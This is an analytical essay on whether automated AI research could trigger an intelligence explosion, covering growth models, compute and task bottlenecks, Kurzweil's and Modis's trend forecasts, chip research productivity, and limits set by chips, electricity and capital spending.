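Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress fades over time when the returns are below 1. The growth rate does fall, but self-limiting progress can still produce large gains before it becomes slow. In the example with λ = 0.7, the cost of running an AI researcher falls by a factor of a thousand within one human career.

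Ord adds that A measures efficiency, so the model describes a labour explosion, with more and more AI researchers of the same ability. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent, though nobody has a comparable equation for intelligence itself.

### How long one round takes

In these equations, improvements feed back instantly, but a real lab has to design, train and deploy a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether a strict intelligence explosion can happen.

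Under the equation dA/dt = A², a quantity A that starts at 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvements instead arrive in rounds that each last one unit of time, A has only doubled by then. Over five rounds it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of rounds.

Growth without limit in finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds, with generation times that shrink fast enough for the total time to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total is infinite, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the generation time halves every round, the total is finite, and A grows without limit in that time even if it gains only the same fixed amount each round.

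Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model between runs. At three months a round, the five rounds in the example would take 15 months. Ord's argument is a good reason to doubt that capability will ever follow a curve to infinity. It is a much weaker reason to doubt self-sustaining acceleration, which needs no infinity and could still multiply A three-million-fold in those 15 months if the gains were that large.

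### Bottlenecks, complements and substitutes

In the models so far, AI can do all the work and nothing else is in short supply. Suppose instead that AI cannot speed up 20% of research work, perhaps because experiments take a fixed time to run. If it makes the rest ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a total speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the rest took no time, the project would still take 20 days, so the total speed-up can never exceed fivefold. Thorstad applied the same arithmetic to computer programs.

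The 20% in this example is a bottleneck, a scarce input that holds back the whole process no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. Sometimes a shortage can be worked around. Researchers who are short of computing power, for example, can design their experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. Economists call two inputs substitutes if a lot of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it cannot. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

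In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) imagine an AI that fully replaces human researchers while computing power stays fixed. The table applies their formula, weighting labour and computing power equally. It shows how many times larger total research effort becomes when only labour grows, and what it takes for progress to keep accelerating.

| Labour multiplied by | Complements (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | Borderline (1) | Substitutes (2) |
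|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Keeps accelerating if | β is below 0 | λ/2 exceeds β | λ exceeds β |

If labour and computing power are complements, a million times as many AI researchers can only double research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as technology improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. They could not tell from their data whether the two inputs are complements or substitutes.

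Whether self-improvement hits a ceiling may depend on what limits the lab's research. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, progress is limited by how many of these experiments they can run. Better algorithms do not increase that number, because they make the experiments and the leading models more powerful in the same proportion. The lab can run more experiments if smaller ones are informative enough. With tests at a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed reduction in experiment size only raises the ceiling. To remove the ceiling, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting how large models will perform from experiments on small ones.

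These cases show why elasticities are unlikely to stay constant. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The Jones model usually treats λ, which is an elasticity, as constant. In the table's example of complements, the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.1 by the time labour has grown ninefold. If λ = 0.9 and β = 0.3, progress accelerates at first, because 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is greater than β, but the acceleration stops once AI is twice as efficient. A lab that measured its elasticities at the start and assumed they were constant would wrongly forecast an explosion.

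### A product of elasticities

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition that does not require one fixed formula for research. It separates algorithmic efficiency from capability, which is what a model can do, and traces the effects of a small gain in efficiency. More efficient algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort makes algorithms improve faster. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of these steps.

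Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in the Jones model. Cunningham and colleagues add this elasticity to the strength of the loop, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. In the Jones model with AI labour, the loop contributes λ, so the total is 1 − β + λ and progress again accelerates if λ exceeds β.

They also rearrange the condition into a product that has to exceed 1:

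returns to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency

For example, suppose the returns to research are 1.2, a 1% rise in capability adds 0.5% to research effort, and a 1% rise in efficiency adds 1.5% to capability. The product of these three elasticities is 0.9, so progress slows down unless outside inputs grow. Raising the effect on research effort from 0.5% to 0.6% increases the product to 1.08, so a modest change in one elasticity can make progress accelerate instead.

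The product also avoids part of the problem of measuring intelligence. If capability rises twice as fast on one scale as on another, each 1% gain on that scale adds half as much to research effort, so the product stays the same. Walsh's objection that exponential growth depends on the choice of scale therefore applies to whether capability accelerates, but not to whether algorithmic efficiency does.

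Bottlenecks can lower these elasticities, and better AI can raise them. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving from OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. So a loop that is too weak today may become strong enough later, and may then weaken again.

### Growth spurts and narrow capabilities

AI will probably help with some parts of model development more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, temporary accelerations that end when the parts AI improves stop mattering or can't be improved further. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Overall efficiency can accelerate for a while, but it can never more than double, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before.

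Limited room for improvement has a similar effect. A kernel is a small program that runs a basic calculation on a chip. If the kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. The paper predicts that AI will help most with tasks where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes more. A burst of improvements to kernels would therefore be weak evidence that the whole research process was about to accelerate.

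They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy. This puts into equations the gap in Chalmers's argument about programming ability.

Broad capabilities can also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them. Those improvements might shrink if, for example, AI systems could generate unlimited practice problems in programming but had too little data on messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, which could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress elsewhere. They do not treat this gap as permanent, because a system built for narrow research might discover how models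 can learn from very few examples, which developers could apply in almost any field.

### Revenue that buys compute

The conditions so far assume a fixed supply of computing power. In the economic version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more data and computing power. Output can mean the output of the whole economy or the revenue of one company. A company with better models earns more and buys more chips, so this loop can operate long before AI changes national economic growth.

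Companies can use the extra compute to run more AI researchers and experiments, which improves algorithms, or to train larger models, which raises capability even if algorithms never improve. The growth model roughly adds up the strengths of all these loops. If the software loop has a strength of 0.7 and the two economic routes contribute 0.2 each, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates, although no single loop could sustain this on its own.

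This is a weaker requirement than acceleration on a fixed stock of chips, because the process now supplies its own hardware. The process is also slower, because someone has to earn the money, build the data centres and make the chips before the next round. The model assumes that investment rises in proportion to output, so a shortage that money cannot quickly fix would weaken the loop. An economic feedback loop could therefore keep AI progress accelerating over years without supporting a runaway within weeks.

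### Whether AI has to automate everything

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as a continuation of automation, with machines taking over one task after another in both research and the production of goods. Their main reason to doubt runaway growth is Baumol's cost disease. As machines make some tasks very cheap, the essential tasks that are hard to improve account for a growing share of costs and set the pace of growth. If a fixed set of these tasks remains, growth eventually stops accelerating, however fast the others become.

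Charles Jones still held a version of this view in 2026. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks economic growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies a very similar model to AI research alone and shows that full automation is not strictly necessary. Tadepalli starts from a flaw in the original Jones model, which counts researchers only by their total productivity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do,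 and efficiency as how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

Suppose AI does 80% of the tasks extremely cheaply, and all human researchers move to the remaining 20%. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, research can speed up at most fivefold, as calculated earlier. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the ceiling is 25-fold. When AI learns to do half of the remaining tasks, these ceilings rise to 10-fold and 100-fold. Research can therefore keep speeding up without full automation, as long as the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

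The model has two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here η (eta) is the percentage by which efficiency rises when AI technology improves by 1%, μ (mu) is the percentage by which the share of tasks only humans can do falls, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With λ = 0.9, β = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, η has to exceed about 0.67 and μ about 0.33. Exceeding one threshold by a wide margin does not make up for missing the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. The number of AI researchers that the same computing power can support does not grow if only capability improves, because that power must be spread across more tasks.

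This is consistent with Aghion and colleagues' point about a fixed remainder, because Tadepalli's remainder never stops shrinking. But it is a strong assumption that each doubling of AI technology removes the same fraction of the tasks still left to people, since the last tasks may well be much harder than the first. If automation stopped at 99%, acceleration would end too, although the ceiling could by then be a hundredfold or higher. Chan and colleagues cite a related result by Davidson and others, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

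Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which was the main obstacle in Whitfill and Wu's model. It treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only a more efficient worker, so it cannot capture an explosion caused by that judgement. Because people always keep some tasks in the model, it also cannot describe what happens after full automation.

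Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI can replace every human researcher, yet progress still slows if computing power and labour are complements and ideas get harder to find. Even without that bottleneck, it slows if λ is smaller than β. An announcement that AI can do all of a lab's research would therefore not show that a runaway had begun, nor would the continued presence of human researchers rule one out.

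The parameters in these equations have to be estimated from data. Using rough figures, Cunningham and colleagues judge the loop too weak for now but strengthening, and Tadepalli puts efficiency almost exactly at its threshold. Better figures would have to come from AI companies, which know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI researchers. To find out whether labour and computing power are substitutes, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers' guesses would be much less reliable than experimental results, but a lab could collect them in an afternoon.

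## Long-run trends in computing and the effort behind them

The price of computing has fallen for more than a century. Kurzweil used that record to argue that technological progress speeds itself up. Economists later studied part of the same record and found that each further doubling of chip density took more research.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, examined 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. He calculated how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy on each, after inflation, and plotted the results on a logarithmic scale. The points curved upwards, which indicates faster than exponential growth, since exponential growth would have given a straight line. By his estimate, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every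 two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls each a paradigm and accepts that each follows an S-curve. He argues that engineers move to a new paradigm when the old one nears its limit, and that the S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought three-dimensional circuits would take over.

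His explanation has two parts. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, and as computing gets more useful, people spend more on it. In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and N is total spending on computing. V rises in proportion to engineers' knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to N × V. This gives

(dV/dt)/V = c · N

where c is a constant. If spending stays level, V grows exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which makes the growth of V double exponential. All of the acceleration in the model therefore comes from rising expenditure. The model also assumes that improvements never get harder to find, so β in the Jones model would be zero.

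Kurzweil fitted a double exponential formula to his machines. It gives the following values.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 11 months |

From this curve he predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain by about 2023 and of the whole human race by about 2049. He estimated that a brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Because the curve is steep, a tenfold error in that estimate would move the first date by only about three years. He also warned that hardware alone would not produce human ability, because software matters too.

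### Counting milestones

Kurzweil applies his law to the whole history of life and technology. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plots major events in that history, and the time between them keeps shrinking. Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks Kurzweil drew the wrong conclusion from it.

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how Modis collected 302 events from 15 lists of turning points and used clusters of dates to reduce them to 28 milestones between the Big Bang and the Internet. Only 12 of the lists were independent. One had no dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Another source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class.

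To turn the milestone dates into a growth curve, Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone that comes 50 years before the next one therefore counts as twice as much change as one that comes 100 years before. The curve is based only on the spacing of the dates, with no separate measurement of change.

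An exponential fit to these dates put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and less than a year later the amount of change would be infinite. A *Washington Monthly* (2005) post about Kurzweil's book had already pointed out that his chart stopped about 30 years before the present, and that extending it implied a major invention roughly every week. Nothing like this happened, so the exponential fit has failed.

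Modis preferred a logistic fit, in which change peaked around the 1990s and the next milestones would come in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2022) kept both dates. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he suggested that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived in 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic curve had predicted. He moved the next milestone to about 2050.

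In his latest version, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) still argues that complexity is probably near its peak, but his own dates do not show one. The gaps after the industrial revolution, modern physics, nuclear energy and the Internet are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. By his formula, the most recent change he can measure is also the largest, and the decline appears only in the part of the curve he extrapolated. He concedes that choosing milestones is subjective and that the method is approximate.

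Modis also suggests that milestones may crowd towards the present in any list, whenever someone writes it, because people remember recent events better than distant ones. That would undermine both fits. An acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that change has slowed. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he compares his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, while child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80%. He thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have mattered much less. His choice of milestones is personal, as everyone's is, so milestones seem almost worthless as evidence for either side. Progress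 in computing can at least be measured in standard units.

### Exponential curves and S-curves

Modis argues more broadly that every natural process that looks exponential eventually turns out to follow a logistic S-curve. An S-curve differs from the matching exponential by 15% once it has reached about 13% of its ceiling, which leaves roughly a sevenfold increase to come. He found that the ceilings for US oil production, transistor counts and world population were at most 14 times the level at which growth began to seriously affect society. He concluded that no trend in Kurzweil's book had enough growth left to produce a Singularity.

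This assumes that Kurzweil's trends have already reached about a tenth of their ceilings, which is what Modis needed to show. Anyone who applied the rule to computing in 1950 would have expected at most a 14-fold improvement. According to Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power per dollar rose about two-billion-fold over the next 50 years.

Modis has a stronger answer to the argument from successive paradigms. He argues that a series of small S-curves usually forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, the small curves get shorter as the large one approaches its ceiling. The shrinking gaps between successive technologies, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration, could therefore mean that the whole series is nearing its limit. However, the small curves are equally short near the beginning of the large one, so an observer cannot tell from their length alone whether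 the large curve is starting or levelling off.

Kurzweil anticipates the objection that resources run out, as they do for rabbits in a new habitat. He replies that technology draws on human ingenuity and the tools each generation provides, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not matter this century. He may be right about the physics, but that does not guarantee that engineers will find each new paradigm on time. His evidence that they will is four successful transitions from one paradigm to the next. "Law" is too strong a word for this trend, because the curve only describes what engineers achieved over one century, with growing budgets, and does not show that they must achieve the same in the next.

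The *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* says that Kurzweil appears to have cherry-picked his examples and omits the many technologies that break his law. Its readers suggested nuclear power, drug discovery and construction costs as counterexamples, and one pointed out that the speed record for a manned aircraft dated from 1976. However, *Technological forecasting* notes that a database of performance trends shows exponential patterns in many technologies. The rates can differ greatly. One commenter on the review estimated that the energy solar panels deliver per dollar had doubled about once a decade, far more slowly than computing. Exponential improvement seems to be common, but it seems rarely to have the speed and acceleration Kurzweil describes.

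Nordmann objects to extrapolating from very few observations. Brain interfaces let people send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But two points fit almost any curve, and the choice of curve changes the forecast enormously. A straight line gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters, while an exponential gives about 1.4 million bits. Both projections also ignore the intense concentration the user needs for every bit, which Nordmann considers the real limit. His objection is weaker against the computing series, which covers 49 machines, but it applies fully when someone uses that series' growth rate to predict progress in medicine or brain science.

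### Moore's law since the mid-2000s

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI released in 2022, has 80 billion. That is about 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly the revised rate.

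Growth has recently been slower than the average. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and the count rose 11-fold over the next ten years, doubling about every 2.9 years. Modis had expected less than an eightfold increase after 2012, with a ceiling by the late 2020s. He was fitting data on Intel's processors, which are a different kind of chip, but he seems to have been right to expect slower growth and to have set the ceiling too low. Counting transistors per chip has also become harder. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell chip has 208 billion, but it consists of two pieces of silicon joined and sold as one chip.

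Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster without using more power. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues had explained why in 1974. If designers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, it uses less power, and the heat from each square millimetre of chip stays the same. Designers could therefore fit in more transistors and raise the clock speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005 because very small transistors leak current even when off, and lowering the voltage further makes the leakage worse. Clock speeds have risen only slowly since then, because faster chips would overheat.

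Manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several processors on one chip. A commenter on the *Review of Kurzweil* noted that newer chips outperformed those of 2005 by about as much as Moore's law would suggest, even with clock speeds as little as half as fast. Another replied that programmers have to rewrite their software to benefit from parallel processors, whereas a faster clock also speeds up existing programs.

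Training neural networks suits parallel hardware because it consists largely of multiplications that a chip can do at the same time. Graphics processors, which Nvidia and others first built for video games, already worked this way. Chip designers then added circuits specifically for neural networks and let them calculate with fewer digits. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed, and so does each further halving. The latest chips use 4-bit numbers, which leaves at most two more halvings before a number is a single bit. The gains from specialization therefore also follow an S-curve.

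Kurzweil can fairly say that a new approach took over when the old one faltered, although it was not the one he predicted. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, but most of the gains came from flat silicon chips specialized for one kind of work. If any source of improvement counts as the next paradigm, however, his claim is very hard to disprove.

In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. In 2001, Kurzweil had put the doubling time at one year, and his formula required it to keep shrinking.

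Nvidia's best consumer graphics cards suggest that this was still true in 2025. The RTX 4090 of October 2022 had a list price of $1,599 and did about 83 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second. The RTX 5090 of January 2025 had a list price of $1,999 and does about 105 trillion, which is almost the same number per dollar. The AI calculations that Nvidia advertises doubled per dollar, but the newer figure counts calculations on 4-bit numbers and the older one counts calculations on 8-bit numbers. Two products cannot establish a trend, and list prices often differ from what people pay.

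The newer card also falls well short of Kurzweil's curve for 2025. It cost about $1,100 in 2001 dollars and performs about 1/500 as many standard calculations per dollar as the curve predicts. Using Nvidia's figure for 4-bit numbers, it performs about 1/16 as many. This comparison is fairer, because Kurzweil had in mind the simpler calculations that neural networks need. Computing power per dollar has kept growing exponentially, but its growth rate seems to have fallen instead of rising as he described.

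### Eighteen times the research

The amount of work chip companies put into these doublings did not stay constant. Nordmann says that Moore's law predicted progress so well partly because the industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much the research effort behind chips grew. Charles Jones's growth equation also underlies many models of self-improving AI. They estimated effort by dividing companies' research and development spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity, which they define as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it, therefore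 fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of nearly 7% a year.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports falling research productivity outside computing. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose fairly steadily while research on seeds grew much faster, so research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Medicine showed a similar decline, measured by comparing the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease with the number of research publications and clinical trials. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

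Believers in the Singularity can point out that chips improved exponentially for more than 40 years even though ideas got harder to find. Critics can reply that this happened only because companies kept adding researchers. The Jones model gives a rough estimate of what would have happened if companies had kept research at its 1971 level, assuming that doubling the staff doubles the speed of progress. Transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold by 2014, or ten doublings, instead of about three-million-fold.

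The same figures count against Kurzweil's model, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to spending on computing (N). If research effort stands in for N, its 18-fold increase should have made progress 18 times faster, but the pace stayed the same. The comparison is loose because N is not research spending, though it would be odd if one had grown without the other.

Falling research productivity in chips is compatible with runaway self-improvement. Research effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled more than 21 times. The returns to research were therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1 at which progress accelerates in the Jones model when the technology supplies its own researchers. Chips did not meet that condition. More transistors per chip gave engineers better design software, but companies still had to hire people to design the chips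 and build factories to make them. Whether AI changes this depends on how fully it can replace those people, and the returns to research in AI itself may be quite different.

### Objections to the measure

This definition of research productivity treats a constant percentage improvement as constant output. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip meant adding 2,300 transistors in 1971, and today it means adding tens of billions. If output were the number of transistors added, research productivity would have risen enormously. Both measures are valid, but the percentage is the relevant one for asking whether exponential growth can continue with a fixed number of researchers.

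Transistor counts also leave out much of what chip companies' research spending produced. The companies worked on power consumption, memory, graphics and reliability, particularly after Dennard scaling ended. Comparing all of their research with transistor counts alone makes research productivity look worse than it was.

Productivity can fall without ideas getting harder to find, because competing firms often do the same research in secret, and the waste grows with the number of firms. In the Jones model, a low λ represents this duplication, while a high β means that ideas are getting harder to find. Cause and effect may also run the other way, with the pace of progress determining spending. If the industry spent whatever it took to meet Moore's schedule, or spent more because chips had become so profitable, the record cannot show how much slower progress would have been on half the budget.

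These objections cast more doubt on the figure of 18 than on the direction of the trend. If two-thirds of the increase in research had gone to other goals, effort per doubling would still have risen nearly sevenfold. The results for crops and medicine suggest the same trend, although the measures are quite different.

### Where researchers look

In the Jones model only the size of the research workforce matters. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that its diversity matters too. A breakthrough draws researchers to the same topic, where they explore fewer directions than they would if they worked on different ones. If new breakthroughs combine neglected ideas, each success could use up some of the ideas available for the next.

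One study examined 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year, it took the ten most distinctive keywords from every abstract and calculated how unequally attention was spread over them. The Gini coefficient it used is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It then rose to 0.33 by 2025. Over the same years, AI's share of the papers grew from 40% to more than 55%.

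The study also recorded 918,862 changes in researchers' main field between AI, computer systems and theory, and 54% of them were moves into AI. The other 46% include everyone who left AI, so the net movement into AI was smaller. Mid-career researchers who were moderately well established were the most likely to switch to AI.

To track ideas, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in the titles and abstracts as an idea. A noun counts as established once it appears in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row, and as dead after three years below that level. After each breakthrough, the number of living ideas rose towards a higher ceiling and then dropped below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition system that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and severe after the Transformer. In the era of large language models, the number has begun to bend downwards before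 reaching its ceiling, though they consider the years since 2022 too few for a firm conclusion. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two advances in determining protein shapes.

Nouns are a poor measure of ideas. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that researchers can describe new methods in familiar words, and that a fashionable term may not represent a discovery. The results held when the study used phrases instead of single nouns, but phrases have the same weakness. The most recent decline could also be partly an artefact of using a December 2025 snapshot. Databases add many papers late, which would make the newest terms look rarer than they are.

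The study also cannot show that the Transformer caused the narrowing, because investment and computing power grew rapidly at the same time. It leaves out the unpublished work of AI companies, where much of the important research now takes place. Its main limitation is that it measures what researchers write about, not how well their systems perform, and AI models improved very quickly in the same years that attention narrowed. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on a successful approach can be efficient, but they worry about what researchers will have left to work with when that approach is exhausted.

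## Chips, electricity, data and money as limits

The approach most AI researchers now use needs a great deal of compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four- to sixfold. To sustain this growth, developers need more chips, electricity, money and training data every year.

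### Training runs and the supply of chips

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the size of training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. Hints of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if developers run their chips for longer or give a larger share of the world's chips to one model. The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months isn't worth the money, and expects training runs for the leading models to reach that length around 2027.

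After that, fivefold growth would require the largest run's share of the world's chips to double every year. That share has some room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. Shifting the rest to final runs would allow the share to double every year for a little over three years, but by the end OpenAI would have no chips left for experiments. In a discussion of AI in 2040, a speaker at Epoch AI thought growth had probably already fallen below fivefold.

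In September 2024 the largest site housing these chips had the computing power of 100,000 H100s. By 2026 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 700,000 and had cost $35 billion. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, slightly faster than the nine-month doubling time that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured for the leading systems up to then.

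The supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the fast memory they need. Demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, although better designs help. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, but their total computing power doubled. TSMC manufactures those chips too, so they do not reduce the dependence on it.

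### Longer waits for larger projects

Larger projects take longer, and investors usually want to see what one project earns before they pay for a much larger one. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated how long a single AI developer would wait at each scale of investment.

| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | under $30 million | almost none |
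| Its own processors | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait for new computing hardware. If OpenAI's stock of computing hardware kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI expected the longer waits to delay this until around 2035.

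The middle rows may be too pessimistic. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. Spending on compute has not slowed yet, and by November 2026 it was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The bottom row is harder to dismiss. No single developer has reached that scale, but four technology companies together now spend more than twice $300 billion a year, which may be why chips are already scarce.

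### Electricity

In January 2026 The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. In July Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power use at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's. The power capacity of the largest site rose from about 300 megawatts in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate to 1.1 gigawatts in 2026.

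The world generates roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, and AI uses about 1% of it. If AI used 20 gigawatts in 2026 and doubled its use every year, it would need 320 gigawatts in 2030, about 9% of today's supply, and nearly three-quarters of today's supply in 2033.

For now the difficulty is delivering a gigawatt of power to one site on time. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, and federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018. Local opposition adds to the delay, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers can save time by reopening closed power stations and by applying for permits before they have funding.

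### How many more years the money could last

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

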